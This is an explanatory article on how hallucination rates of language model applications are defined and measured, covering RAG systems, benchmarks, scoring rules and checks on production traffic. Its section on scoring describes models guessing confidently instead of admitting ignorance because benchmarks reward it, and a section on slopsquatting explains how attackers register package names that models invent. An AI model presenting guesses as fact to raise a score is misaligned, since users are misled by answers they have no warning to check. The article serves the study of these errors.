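# Measuring hallucination rates in deployed language model applications

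## What counts as a hallucination and what the rate is a share of

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on very large collections of text rather than entering its knowledge as a set of rules. When it predicts wrongly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this method, called deep learning, at length. Training produces fluent writing on almost any subject but not a list of checked facts, and a false sentence can sound as confident as a true one.

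A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the source the system was meant to use does not support. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a Government Digital Service blog post by the team behind the British government's website, defines the term more simply as a response that contains incorrect information "but presents it as fact".

Measuring a hallucination rate requires choosing which errors to count in the numerator and what to count in the denominator, and published rates differ on both.

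### The model and the application around it

Most people use language models only through applications. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They proposed that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the connection strengths set by training), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A deployed application is a system that real users can reach.

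GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about British government guidance, illustrates how many components an application can have besides its language model. According to the Government Digital Service's official record of the tool, *GOV.UK Chat*, the October 2025 version used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no further training by the government. It also included a database of roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into about 700,000 passages, and a phone app that showed each answer with links to its source pages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes other components. A router sorts incoming messages into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions. Written instructions tell the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks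 the draft answer before the user sees it.

An error rate for Claude Sonnet 4 alone would be a poor guide to the error rate of GOV.UK Chat, because a stricter filter, or a router that rejects more questions, changes the application's error rate without changing the model's.

The database is there because GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which the system first looks up documents and then writes an answer from them. It works in three steps:

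1. The software converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the lists it has already computed for every passage in the database, and picks out the closest passages.
2. It places those passages in the model's input, together with the question and the standing instructions.
3. The model writes an answer from that material.

RAG reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them, and it makes them harder to trace. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) point out in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* that a bad answer may come from retrieval, writing or both. An answer can mislead the user because the system retrieved the page for the wrong benefit, even if the model summarised that page perfectly, or because the model misread the right page.

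### Five answers to one question

The Home Heating Grant is a benefit invented for this example. According to its official page, people aged 66 or over can claim £300 a year if their savings are below £10,000. The government pays the grant in November, but the page doesn't include the month. A 68-year-old woman asks a RAG chatbot whether she can get the grant and how much it is. The system retrieves the right page, and the model might then write any of the following.

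| Answer | True? | Supported by the page? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, if your savings are below £10,000. It pays £300 a year." | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| "Yes, if your savings are below £10,000. It pays £400 a year." | No | No | Factuality error and faithfulness error |
| "Yes, if your savings are below £10,000. It pays £300 a year, in November." | Yes | Not the month | Faithfulness error |
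| "You are old enough for the grant, which pays £300 a year." | Yes | Yes | Omission |
| "I can't find an answer to that. Please call the helpline." | Makes no claim | Makes no claim | Abstention |

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with the facts. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied documents do not support, even if it is true. Staying within the documents is called groundedness. The £400 is both kinds of error. The remark about November is only a faithfulness error. It is correct, but the model did not get it from the page, and another detail it adds without support may be wrong. If the page were out of date and still gave last year's £280, an answer of "£280" would be grounded but false.

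Nothing in the fourth answer is false or unsupported, but if the woman has £20,000 in the bank, her application will fail. This is an omission, a missing fact, condition or exception without which the answer misleads. Counting false statements does not detect omissions. The fifth answer is an abstention, a response in which the system declines to answer or says it does not know. It gives her no false information but does not help her.

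Practitioners treat groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate qualities, as the Government Digital Service does in its criteria for GOV.UK Chat. Researchers categorize errors less consistently. Many distinguish intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. This scheme overlaps with the distinction between factuality and faithfulness, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap as a sign that the field is still settling its categories.

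Some of the confusion arises because the word's meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where it covered any unsupported passage, even a true one. It is now used loosely for anything factually wrong. In their example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

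Liu and colleagues' remedy is to require every evaluation to state what it treats as the truth, which part of that truth the system could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. In the example of the out-of-date grant page, whether "£280" counts as a hallucination depends entirely on which source takes precedence. They also count only false claims as hallucinations, and label a claim "unknown" if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. If the official page were the only reference, the remark about November would therefore not count as a hallucination under their definition, though it counts as a faithfulness error in most RAG evaluations.

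### Confident errors and admissions of doubt

Researchers also disagree about whether a tentative wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps £400", is a hallucination. The fullest check so far of how they handle this is *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford. It covers the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% counted any factual error, however tentative the wording, 21% counted output unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicts itself.

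They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should keep hallucination separate from uncertainty, but four reported having done so in their own work. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues argue for the strict reading, in which a hallucination is a confident incorrect response. Unlike a reply that expresses doubt, such a response gives the reader no warning to check. The researchers divide confident errors into two kinds with what they call a re-elicitation test. The tester repeats a question the model got wrong in many equivalent ways, using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions about the form of the answer, and different randomness settings. If any attempt produces the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The term comes from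 psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If no attempt produces the correct answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If no attempt is correct but the model expresses doubt at least once, the question goes into a third class, expressed uncertainty, which does not count as hallucination.

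The test used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered trivia and short factual questions with no documents to consult. Labels based on about ten paraphrases closely matched those based on the full set of thirty. The confabulation count is still an upper limit, since an eleventh paraphrase might succeed where ten failed. When every instruction demanded a bare answer, semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors, confabulations 36% and expressed uncertainty 2%. When the researchers added one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

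Distinguishing semantic illusions from confabulations is useful because they respond to different repairs. Correction methods that use uncertainty signals fixed about 30% of semantic illusions and 4% of confabulations. If rewording the question produces the right answer, the operator may not need to give the model more documents.

The test doesn't reliably count the hallucinations users see, because it labels each question using the replies to several attempts, and a user sees only one reply. Under the formal rules, a question counts as "expressed uncertainty" if any attempt produced an admission of doubt, even if the reply to the original wording was flatly false. The fall from 36% to 4% therefore involved no change in the original replies. The rules also count an honest "I don't know" to the original wording as a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, if some paraphrase draws out the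 right answer. The strict definition avoids this problem if the person measuring applies it to the reply the user saw.

The same paper examines software designed to detect hallucinations. Seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty gave expressed uncertainty their highest average score, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. When the labelling included the "I don't know" instruction, the figures were 0.57, 0.42 and 0.42, and the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. The sizes of these gaps are unreliable, because scores vary widely between detectors and expressed uncertainty made up only 2% of the errors in the first comparison. The direction of the gaps is still a problem for anyone buying such a tool, because a detector can do well in an evaluation by flagging replies that already express doubt.

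The strict definition has a clear advantage for a public service because it does not count abstentions as errors. Counting them would give the operator a reason to make the chatbot guess. Where guidance is thin, the Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer with its limits stated, or no answer, to a misleading one.

The definition also excludes hedged wrong answers, although a claimant may still act on "perhaps £400". Liu and colleagues concede that hedged claims need their own rules, and add that when a system abstains, it avoids a false statement but the user's task still fails. The definition doesn't count omissions either, so a system can have a low hallucination count and still leave out a lot. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a 15-question test of coding assistants, deducts points separately for hallucinated and missing information. Of the four models with the fewest answers containing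 hallucinations, three scored poorly overall, and they lost most of their points for missing information.

### Claims, responses and conversations

A long answer with one false statement and twenty true ones can be counted as about 5% wrong or as one bad answer. To get the first figure, evaluators break each answer into claims, which are single statements they can check separately. The claim-level rate is the share of all checked claims that are hallucinated. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucinated claim, though some studies count only responses with a serious one.

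The two can lie very far apart. Das and colleagues tested eight RAG systems on legal questions, 149 of them about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One system, which paired a keyword search with the model GPT-5, hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims and in 20.1% of its answers. Its answers were long, with about 18 claims each, so even a rare error had many chances to occur. If every claim in an answer of *n* claims had the same independent probability *p* of being hallucinated, the expected response-level rate would be

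1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Thirty of the 149 answers contained hallucinations, with 51 hallucinated claims out of roughly 2,670. That is 1.9% of all claims. The published 1.5% appears to be an average of each answer's own percentage, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. With *p* at 1.9% and *n* at 18, the formula predicts that 29% of answers would contain a hallucination. The actual share was lower, at 20%, partly because answers varied in length and partly because hallucinations clustered, with 15 of the 30 affected answers containing 36 of the 51 hallucinated claims.

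The response-level rate measures the risk to someone who asks one question and acts on the reply. The claim-level rate is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how dense the errors are, but it is easier to make look good, because padding an answer with safe, obvious truths lowers the rate without removing any errors. In some fields, claims cannot be judged in isolation. *HalluHard* (2026) uses a response-level rate for computer code because a command that looks invented on its own may be defined a few lines earlier.

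The definition of the error matters as much here as the unit. Das and colleagues' main rates include claims that the reference answer neither supports nor contradicts. They also report a strict rate for contradicted claims alone, which lowers the share of faulty answers on the privacy questions from 36.2% to 5.3% for another of the eight systems. The two rates are only roughly comparable, though. On a second set of questions, about civil law in French, several systems have a strict rate above their main rate, which could not happen if both counts used the same labels.

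A hallucination rate can also be a share of conversations, a larger unit still. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 400 real conversations of two exchanges each. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%), so both responses were faulty in 88 conversations. The chats date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but for any model, the rate per conversation can rise further above the rate per response as conversations get longer. Ren and colleagues also define hallucination widely, including responses that conflicted with the user's request, such as one that described a drug when the user had asked how to make it. These made up 85 of the 251 cases, and many other studies would call them failures to answer.

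### Three denominators for the same ten errors

Abstentions cause the last complication. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions, answers 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer 20. Three different "hallucination rates" can be calculated from these counts.

The ten errors are 10% of all questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate this way, as wrong answers divided by questions asked. The rate estimates how often a user who asks a question will get a wrong answer.

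If a chatbot attempts 80 of 100 questions and hallucinates in 10 of its answers, the hallucination rate is 10% of all questions and 12.5% of attempted answers. The second rate estimates how far a user can trust an answer once the chatbot has given one. Multiplying it by coverage, the share of questions that the system attempts, gives the first rate (80% of 12.5% is 10%).

The false answers are also 33% of the 30 questions that the chatbot did not answer correctly. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well healthcare assistants remember patients' details, defines its hallucination rate this way. The figure measures how often a system invents an answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. It is not enough alone to work out how often anyone receives a false answer, as two more hypothetical chatbots show.

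| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of all questions | Share of attempted answers | Share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Never declines | 97 | 3 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| Declines almost everything | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 50% | 5% |

The second chatbot scores best of the three on the first two measures and as badly as possible on the third. The chatbot that declines almost everything looks respectable on two of the measures, but half of what it tells people is wrong.

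The same effect occurs in real models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a general-knowledge test, two models each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% because the first declined to answer far more often. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers, from which a reader can calculate every version of the rate.

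In a deployed application, the three counts take some judgement. GOV.UK Chat gives partial answers on purpose, and a reply like "you are old enough, but I can't find the amount" is part answer and part abstention. The evaluator must also decide whether to include messages that the router or the first filter turned away in the total. If 10 of the 20 declined questions in the example were unrelated to the service, leaving them out would make the ten errors 11% of the total.

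## Rates measured on fixed question sets

Correct, wrong and declined answers are easiest to count with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models under the same conditions. Each question has a reference answer. A grader, now usually another language model, compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it. A scoring rule then turns the labels into a rate.

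In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The grader labels "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a source, the grader labels the reply "not attempted". When the question is about a person's identity, a reply that admits ignorance and then names two possible people also gets this label, so tentative errors are mostly not counted.

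### Short factual questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in October 2024, set the pattern for this kind of test. It has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time, and GPT-4o answered 38% of them correctly without web search. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original after they had removed duplicates and wrong reference answers. By then the original was too easy for systems with web search. *HalluHard* cites scores of 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty, so it has little room left to measure improvement in systems that can search.

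AA-Omniscience is a harder test of the same kind. Jackson and Keating built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the team tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were difficult enough. Models taking the test get no documents or search tool, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

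The benchmark's hallucination rate uses the third denominator compared earlier, the questions not answered correctly, including those with partly correct answers. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model work longest before it answers. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the newer model had not simply declined more questions that the older one could answer.

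The 51% does not mean that half of GPT-6 Astra's answers are false. If *A* is the share of questions answered correctly and *h* is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

*h* × (1 − *A*)

If accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions (92% of 44%) to about 20% (51% of 40%). Reading the published rates of 92% and 51% as shares of all questions would therefore overestimate both models' errors by a factor of more than two.

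The gap is wider still for the best current model. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% that it did not get right, so the most accurate model on the list has a hallucination rate of more than half. (The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not comparable with those from September.)

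A low rate can be just as misleading. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis placed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. Models of that size know few of the answers, and these two almost certainly got their low rates by declining most of the questions.

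The measure does not show how often a model is wrong when it gives an answer. In the launch results from November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the more reliable models, and it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 49% for GPT-5. But leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

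### Answers from a supplied document

Other benchmarks give the model a document and count faithfulness errors. The best known is the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Each model is asked to summarise the same documents using only the facts in them, and a program trained to spot unsupported statements checks the summaries. The leaderboard publishes the share of summaries that fail, which is a response-level rate.

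In November 2025 Vectara replaced its original documents, which were mostly short news articles, with more than 7,700 articles, many of them much longer and from technical fields. The best models had reached rates below 1% on the old set, but several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, had rates above 10% on the new one. A Vectara rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set it comes from.

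A model can do well on such a test by writing very little, since a one-line summary makes few claims that could be unsupported. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark (2024) guards against this with a two-step check. Judge models first check whether the response adequately answers the user's request, and reject it if it doesn't. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. The score is the share of responses that pass both steps, so subtracting it from 100% gives a failure rate that includes inadequate answers as well as unsupported ones.

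Newer tests apply the same idea to longer work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 unpublished legal tasks developed with the legal software company Harvey. In each task, a model reads the case documents and writes something a lawyer would need, such as a memo or a deposition summary. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Hallucinations include contradicting the case documents and attributing to them something they don't contain. The check doesn't cover citations of case law, so it would not flag an invented precedent. This is a serious gap for a law firm, and the test needs to be paired with a factuality check.

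### Long conversations

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, tests whether models stay accurate over several exchanges. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three rounds. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

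In the first three subjects, the researchers ran 100 conversations per model and checked up to five claims from each reply. The judging software looks for the cited source, opens it, and compares the claim with the full text. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support what the model wrote. This standard is strict enough that one unsupported detail fails a claim. Under the judge's instructions for legal questions, a citation with the wrong year also fails, even if the case is real and the model described it correctly.

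Web search roughly halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
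| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The averages combine claim-level rates for the first three subjects with a response-level rate for programming, so they are useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often any particular kind of error occurs. They also don't show that Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search on programming, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on law.

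The main effect of search was to reduce invented references. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source failed to support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. This was partly because many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they had found. A citation to a real paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

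Hallucination rates rose from round to round in law, research and medicine. The researchers attribute this to the model rereading the whole conversation before each reply and building on its own earlier mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first round, depending on the model, appeared again later. Their explanation can account for only part of the rise, because most of the incorrect references did not recur. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the simulated user was instructed to ask about particular precedents or principles. In programming the rate fell, probably because those conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function.

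### Invented software packages

Programmers download ready-made software, called packages, by name from public registries. Language models sometimes write code that calls for a package that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and deliver malicious software to anyone who follows the model's suggestion. This is called slopsquatting. This kind of hallucination is easy to benchmark because the grader only has to look the name up in the registry, so nobody needs to write reference answers.

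In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models about 40,000 programming requests in April 2026. The requests came from an earlier study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who found that commercial models of 2024 invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open-source models invented 21.7%. The newer models invented 3.6% to 5.0%, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with openly available weights, was not an outlier. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, excludes requests that a model refused or answered without usable code.

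| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all responses with an invented package | Refused or no usable code | Share of remaining responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
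| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on the first measure and first on the second, mostly because it produced no usable code for almost a third of the requests. When those requests are excluded, it ranks in the middle.

These figures come from a November 2026 revision of the study. Earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted some real but newer packages as invented. They also counted correct code as hallucinated when a package is imported under a different name from the one used to install it, such as "opencv-python", which is imported as "cv2". Checking the live registries and removing these cases lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Similar errors in reference data can inflate the measured hallucination rate in any benchmark.

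The wording of the requests made a larger difference. Half came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and a language model wrote the rest. Each half had two subsets. Pooled over all five models, the invented share was 2.28% and 3.10% in the Stack Overflow subsets and 4.79% and 5.44% in the machine-written ones. Churilov concludes that rates measured on curated human questions are a lower bound on the rates users will encounter. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that real requests to a coding assistant look more like the machine-written ones, and the study did not include any real requests. A deployed assistant may also check the registry before it installs anything, which these models could not do.

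The errors have consequences, though rare ones so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, at least one with malware. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach the users of several companies at once.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that benchmarks help cause the errors they measure. Some errors are inevitable in a model that has only learned to predict text, because many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely in the training data to form a pattern. The model could still answer "I don't know", but it tends not to, they argue, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most influential benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either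 a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Under that rule, a model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and none for abstaining. As in an exam without negative marking, guessing never lowers the score, however unsure the model is. In the launch results of AA-Omniscience, for example, GPT-5 beat Claude 4.1 Opus on accuracy by 39% to 36%, but it answered about 49% of the questions wrong, compared with about 31% for Opus.

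Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that is right with probability *q* can expect

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

points from answering. This is more than zero only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the test-setter solves *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) for *k* and gets

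*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a model that is 80% sure, the choice then depends on the confidence the test demands:

| Required confidence *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

AA-Omniscience follows only part of this advice. Its main score deducts one point per wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is at least 50% confident. The instructions warn against wrong answers but don't state the penalty. A model that is 60% confident therefore can't determine whether to answer, as it should if the penalty is one point, or abstain, as it should if the penalty is three. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the instructions for this reason, and because the same model could then be tested at several levels of caution.

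One objection to penalising errors is that it rewards models for not answering. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. They reply that even the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions, and they suggest that a smaller penalty would reduce the problem. At half a point per error, a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of 0. However, the confidence needed to justify answering would fall to a third, which is far too low for medical or benefits advice. Publishing accuracy next to the penalised score seems better, because it would expose a model that never answers.

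*HalluHard* offers indirect support for the idea that models may guess because of how benchmarks score them. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to decline questions about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, and to invent answers about real but obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a real item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to give a guess a chance of being right. A model trained to maximize its score would behave this way, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't show that scoring was the cause. Penalizing wrong answers also doesn't prevent errors the model is sure of. A model that is 95% confident of a popular misconception will answer at any of the thresholds in the table.

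Instructing a model to abstain has not been enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was told that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, yet it still gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it did not get right. Kalai and colleagues would expect this, because their proposal depends on changing what developers train for, and one benchmark that favors abstaining gives developers little reason to change when many others reward guessing.

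The details of a scoring rule can create new incentives. In Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, AA-Omniscience counts for 15 points out of 100, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model with about the same results as Claude Fable 5.2, with 2,370 of the 3,000 questions correct, 360 wrong, and 270 declined or partly right, would earn 10.04 points. If it turned 100 of those 270 into correct answers, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 82%. But its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it got wrong, would also rise, from 57% (360 of 630) to 68% (360 of 530), and its total would fall to 9.84. The model would lose points even though it answered more questions correctly and made no additional errors. A fixed deduction per wrong answer doesn't have this flaw.

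### From a benchmark to an application

Even a well-scored benchmark is a poor predictor of the error rate in a particular product. *HalluHard* reports that GPT-5 models hallucinate in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. On *HalluHard*'s own questions, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 64.8%. Both tests used models from the same family without web search. The difference comes from the choice of questions and the strictness of the check.

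Benchmark designers choose hard questions on purpose, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. To build the Arabic benchmark in *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tried candidate questions on several models, kept the ones most likely to cause hallucinations, and then added others they had not tried. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate is a poor estimate of how often Arabic speakers receive false answers.

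Where a benchmark publishes separate rates for different kinds of question, an operator can correct for part of this by weighting each rate by its share of the application's own traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a package in 5.11% of its responses to requests about the programming language Python and 0.60% of those about JavaScript. Churilov used equal numbers of each, and the overall rate was 2.75%. For a company whose requests are four-fifths JavaScript, the estimate would be

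0.8 × 0.60% + 0.2 × 5.11% ≈ 1.5%

That is still only an estimate, because the company's requests will differ from the benchmark's in other ways too.

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall from memory, while a service like GOV.UK Chat gives the model the relevant pages and requires its answers to stay within them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit applications with search tools, because a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can look up the answer. This is plausible, but their benchmark doesn't test how well a model uses what it finds.

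Instructions and model settings also affect the measured rate. AA-Omniscience instructs models to give only the answer, without an explanation, and *HalluHard* requires a citation for every claim, which gives the model more to get wrong. Few public chatbots are given either instruction. On *HalluHard*'s legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and in 25.7% at high reasoning effort. An operator who chooses a model for its published score and then runs it on a cheaper setting may get a very different rate.

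Leaked questions bias hallucination rates downwards. Once a benchmark is on the internet, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and a model can then repeat the right answer to a question it would otherwise have got wrong. Artificial Analysis released only a tenth of its original questions for this reason. The precaution seems to have worked so far. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the public questions were not meaningfully easier. The package study's requests have been public since January 2025, and Churilov did not write new ones for comparison, so the true rates of the five models may be higher than 3.6% to 5.0%.

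## Rates measured on real users' conversations

The most direct way to learn how often an application hallucinates is to check what it tells its users. Production traffic, the questions that real users put to a live service, contains the mix of topics, half-explained problems and typing errors that a benchmark designer can only guess at. A popular service handles too many conversations to check them all, so the operator checks a sample. The meaning of the measured rate depends on how the operator chose that sample.

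| Source of the sample | What it can estimate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the logs | The overall rate for the traffic in the logs | Misses conversations the operator may not read |
| Selection by topic or risk | The rate within that topic | Usually too high for the whole service, because operators pick risky topics |
| Old prompts replayed through a new model | The new model's rate before release | Can be too high or too low, because users and tools change |
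| Conversations that users flagged | Which of two models does better on hard cases | Far too high as an overall rate, and blind to errors users did not notice |
| Complaints and app reviews | The kinds of error that upset people | Unknown, because nobody knows how many answers lie behind each complaint |

### Random samples and topic samples

If an operator samples replies at random, people who send many messages supply more of them. This gives a rate per reply, and the share of users who have received a false answer may be much higher. A sample from a single week can also be a poor guide to the following month. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between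 that model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this.

Sampling by topic helps when risky questions are rare. If one message in a thousand is about tax, a random sample of 2,000 messages will contain about two. OpenAI uses a language model to pick out prompts on subjects such as law, tax and current events, and calculates a separate rate for each. The rate for tax questions is useful to people who ask them, but it is a poor guide to the rate for the whole service unless the operator also knows how common each topic is.

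### How OpenAI checks ChatGPT's answers

The most detailed public account of a hallucination measurement on a mass-market chatbot is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model's release. The measurement has four steps:

1. Researchers assemble prompts that are representative of real ChatGPT conversations.
2. The model under test answers each prompt, with web browsing switched on.
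3. A grading model extracts the factual claims from each answer, checks them on the web, and marks any errors as major or minor.
4. The researchers calculate the share of claims with an error of either kind, and the share of responses with at least one major error.

In the card, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results for two GPT-5 models and the older models they replaced. The fourth column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how many responses would contain an error of any size if errors were independent.

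| Model | Claims with any error | Correct claims per response | Expected share of responses with any error | Reported share of responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response means about 7.5 claims in total, since 95.5% of them were correct. The formula for independent errors then gives

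1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%

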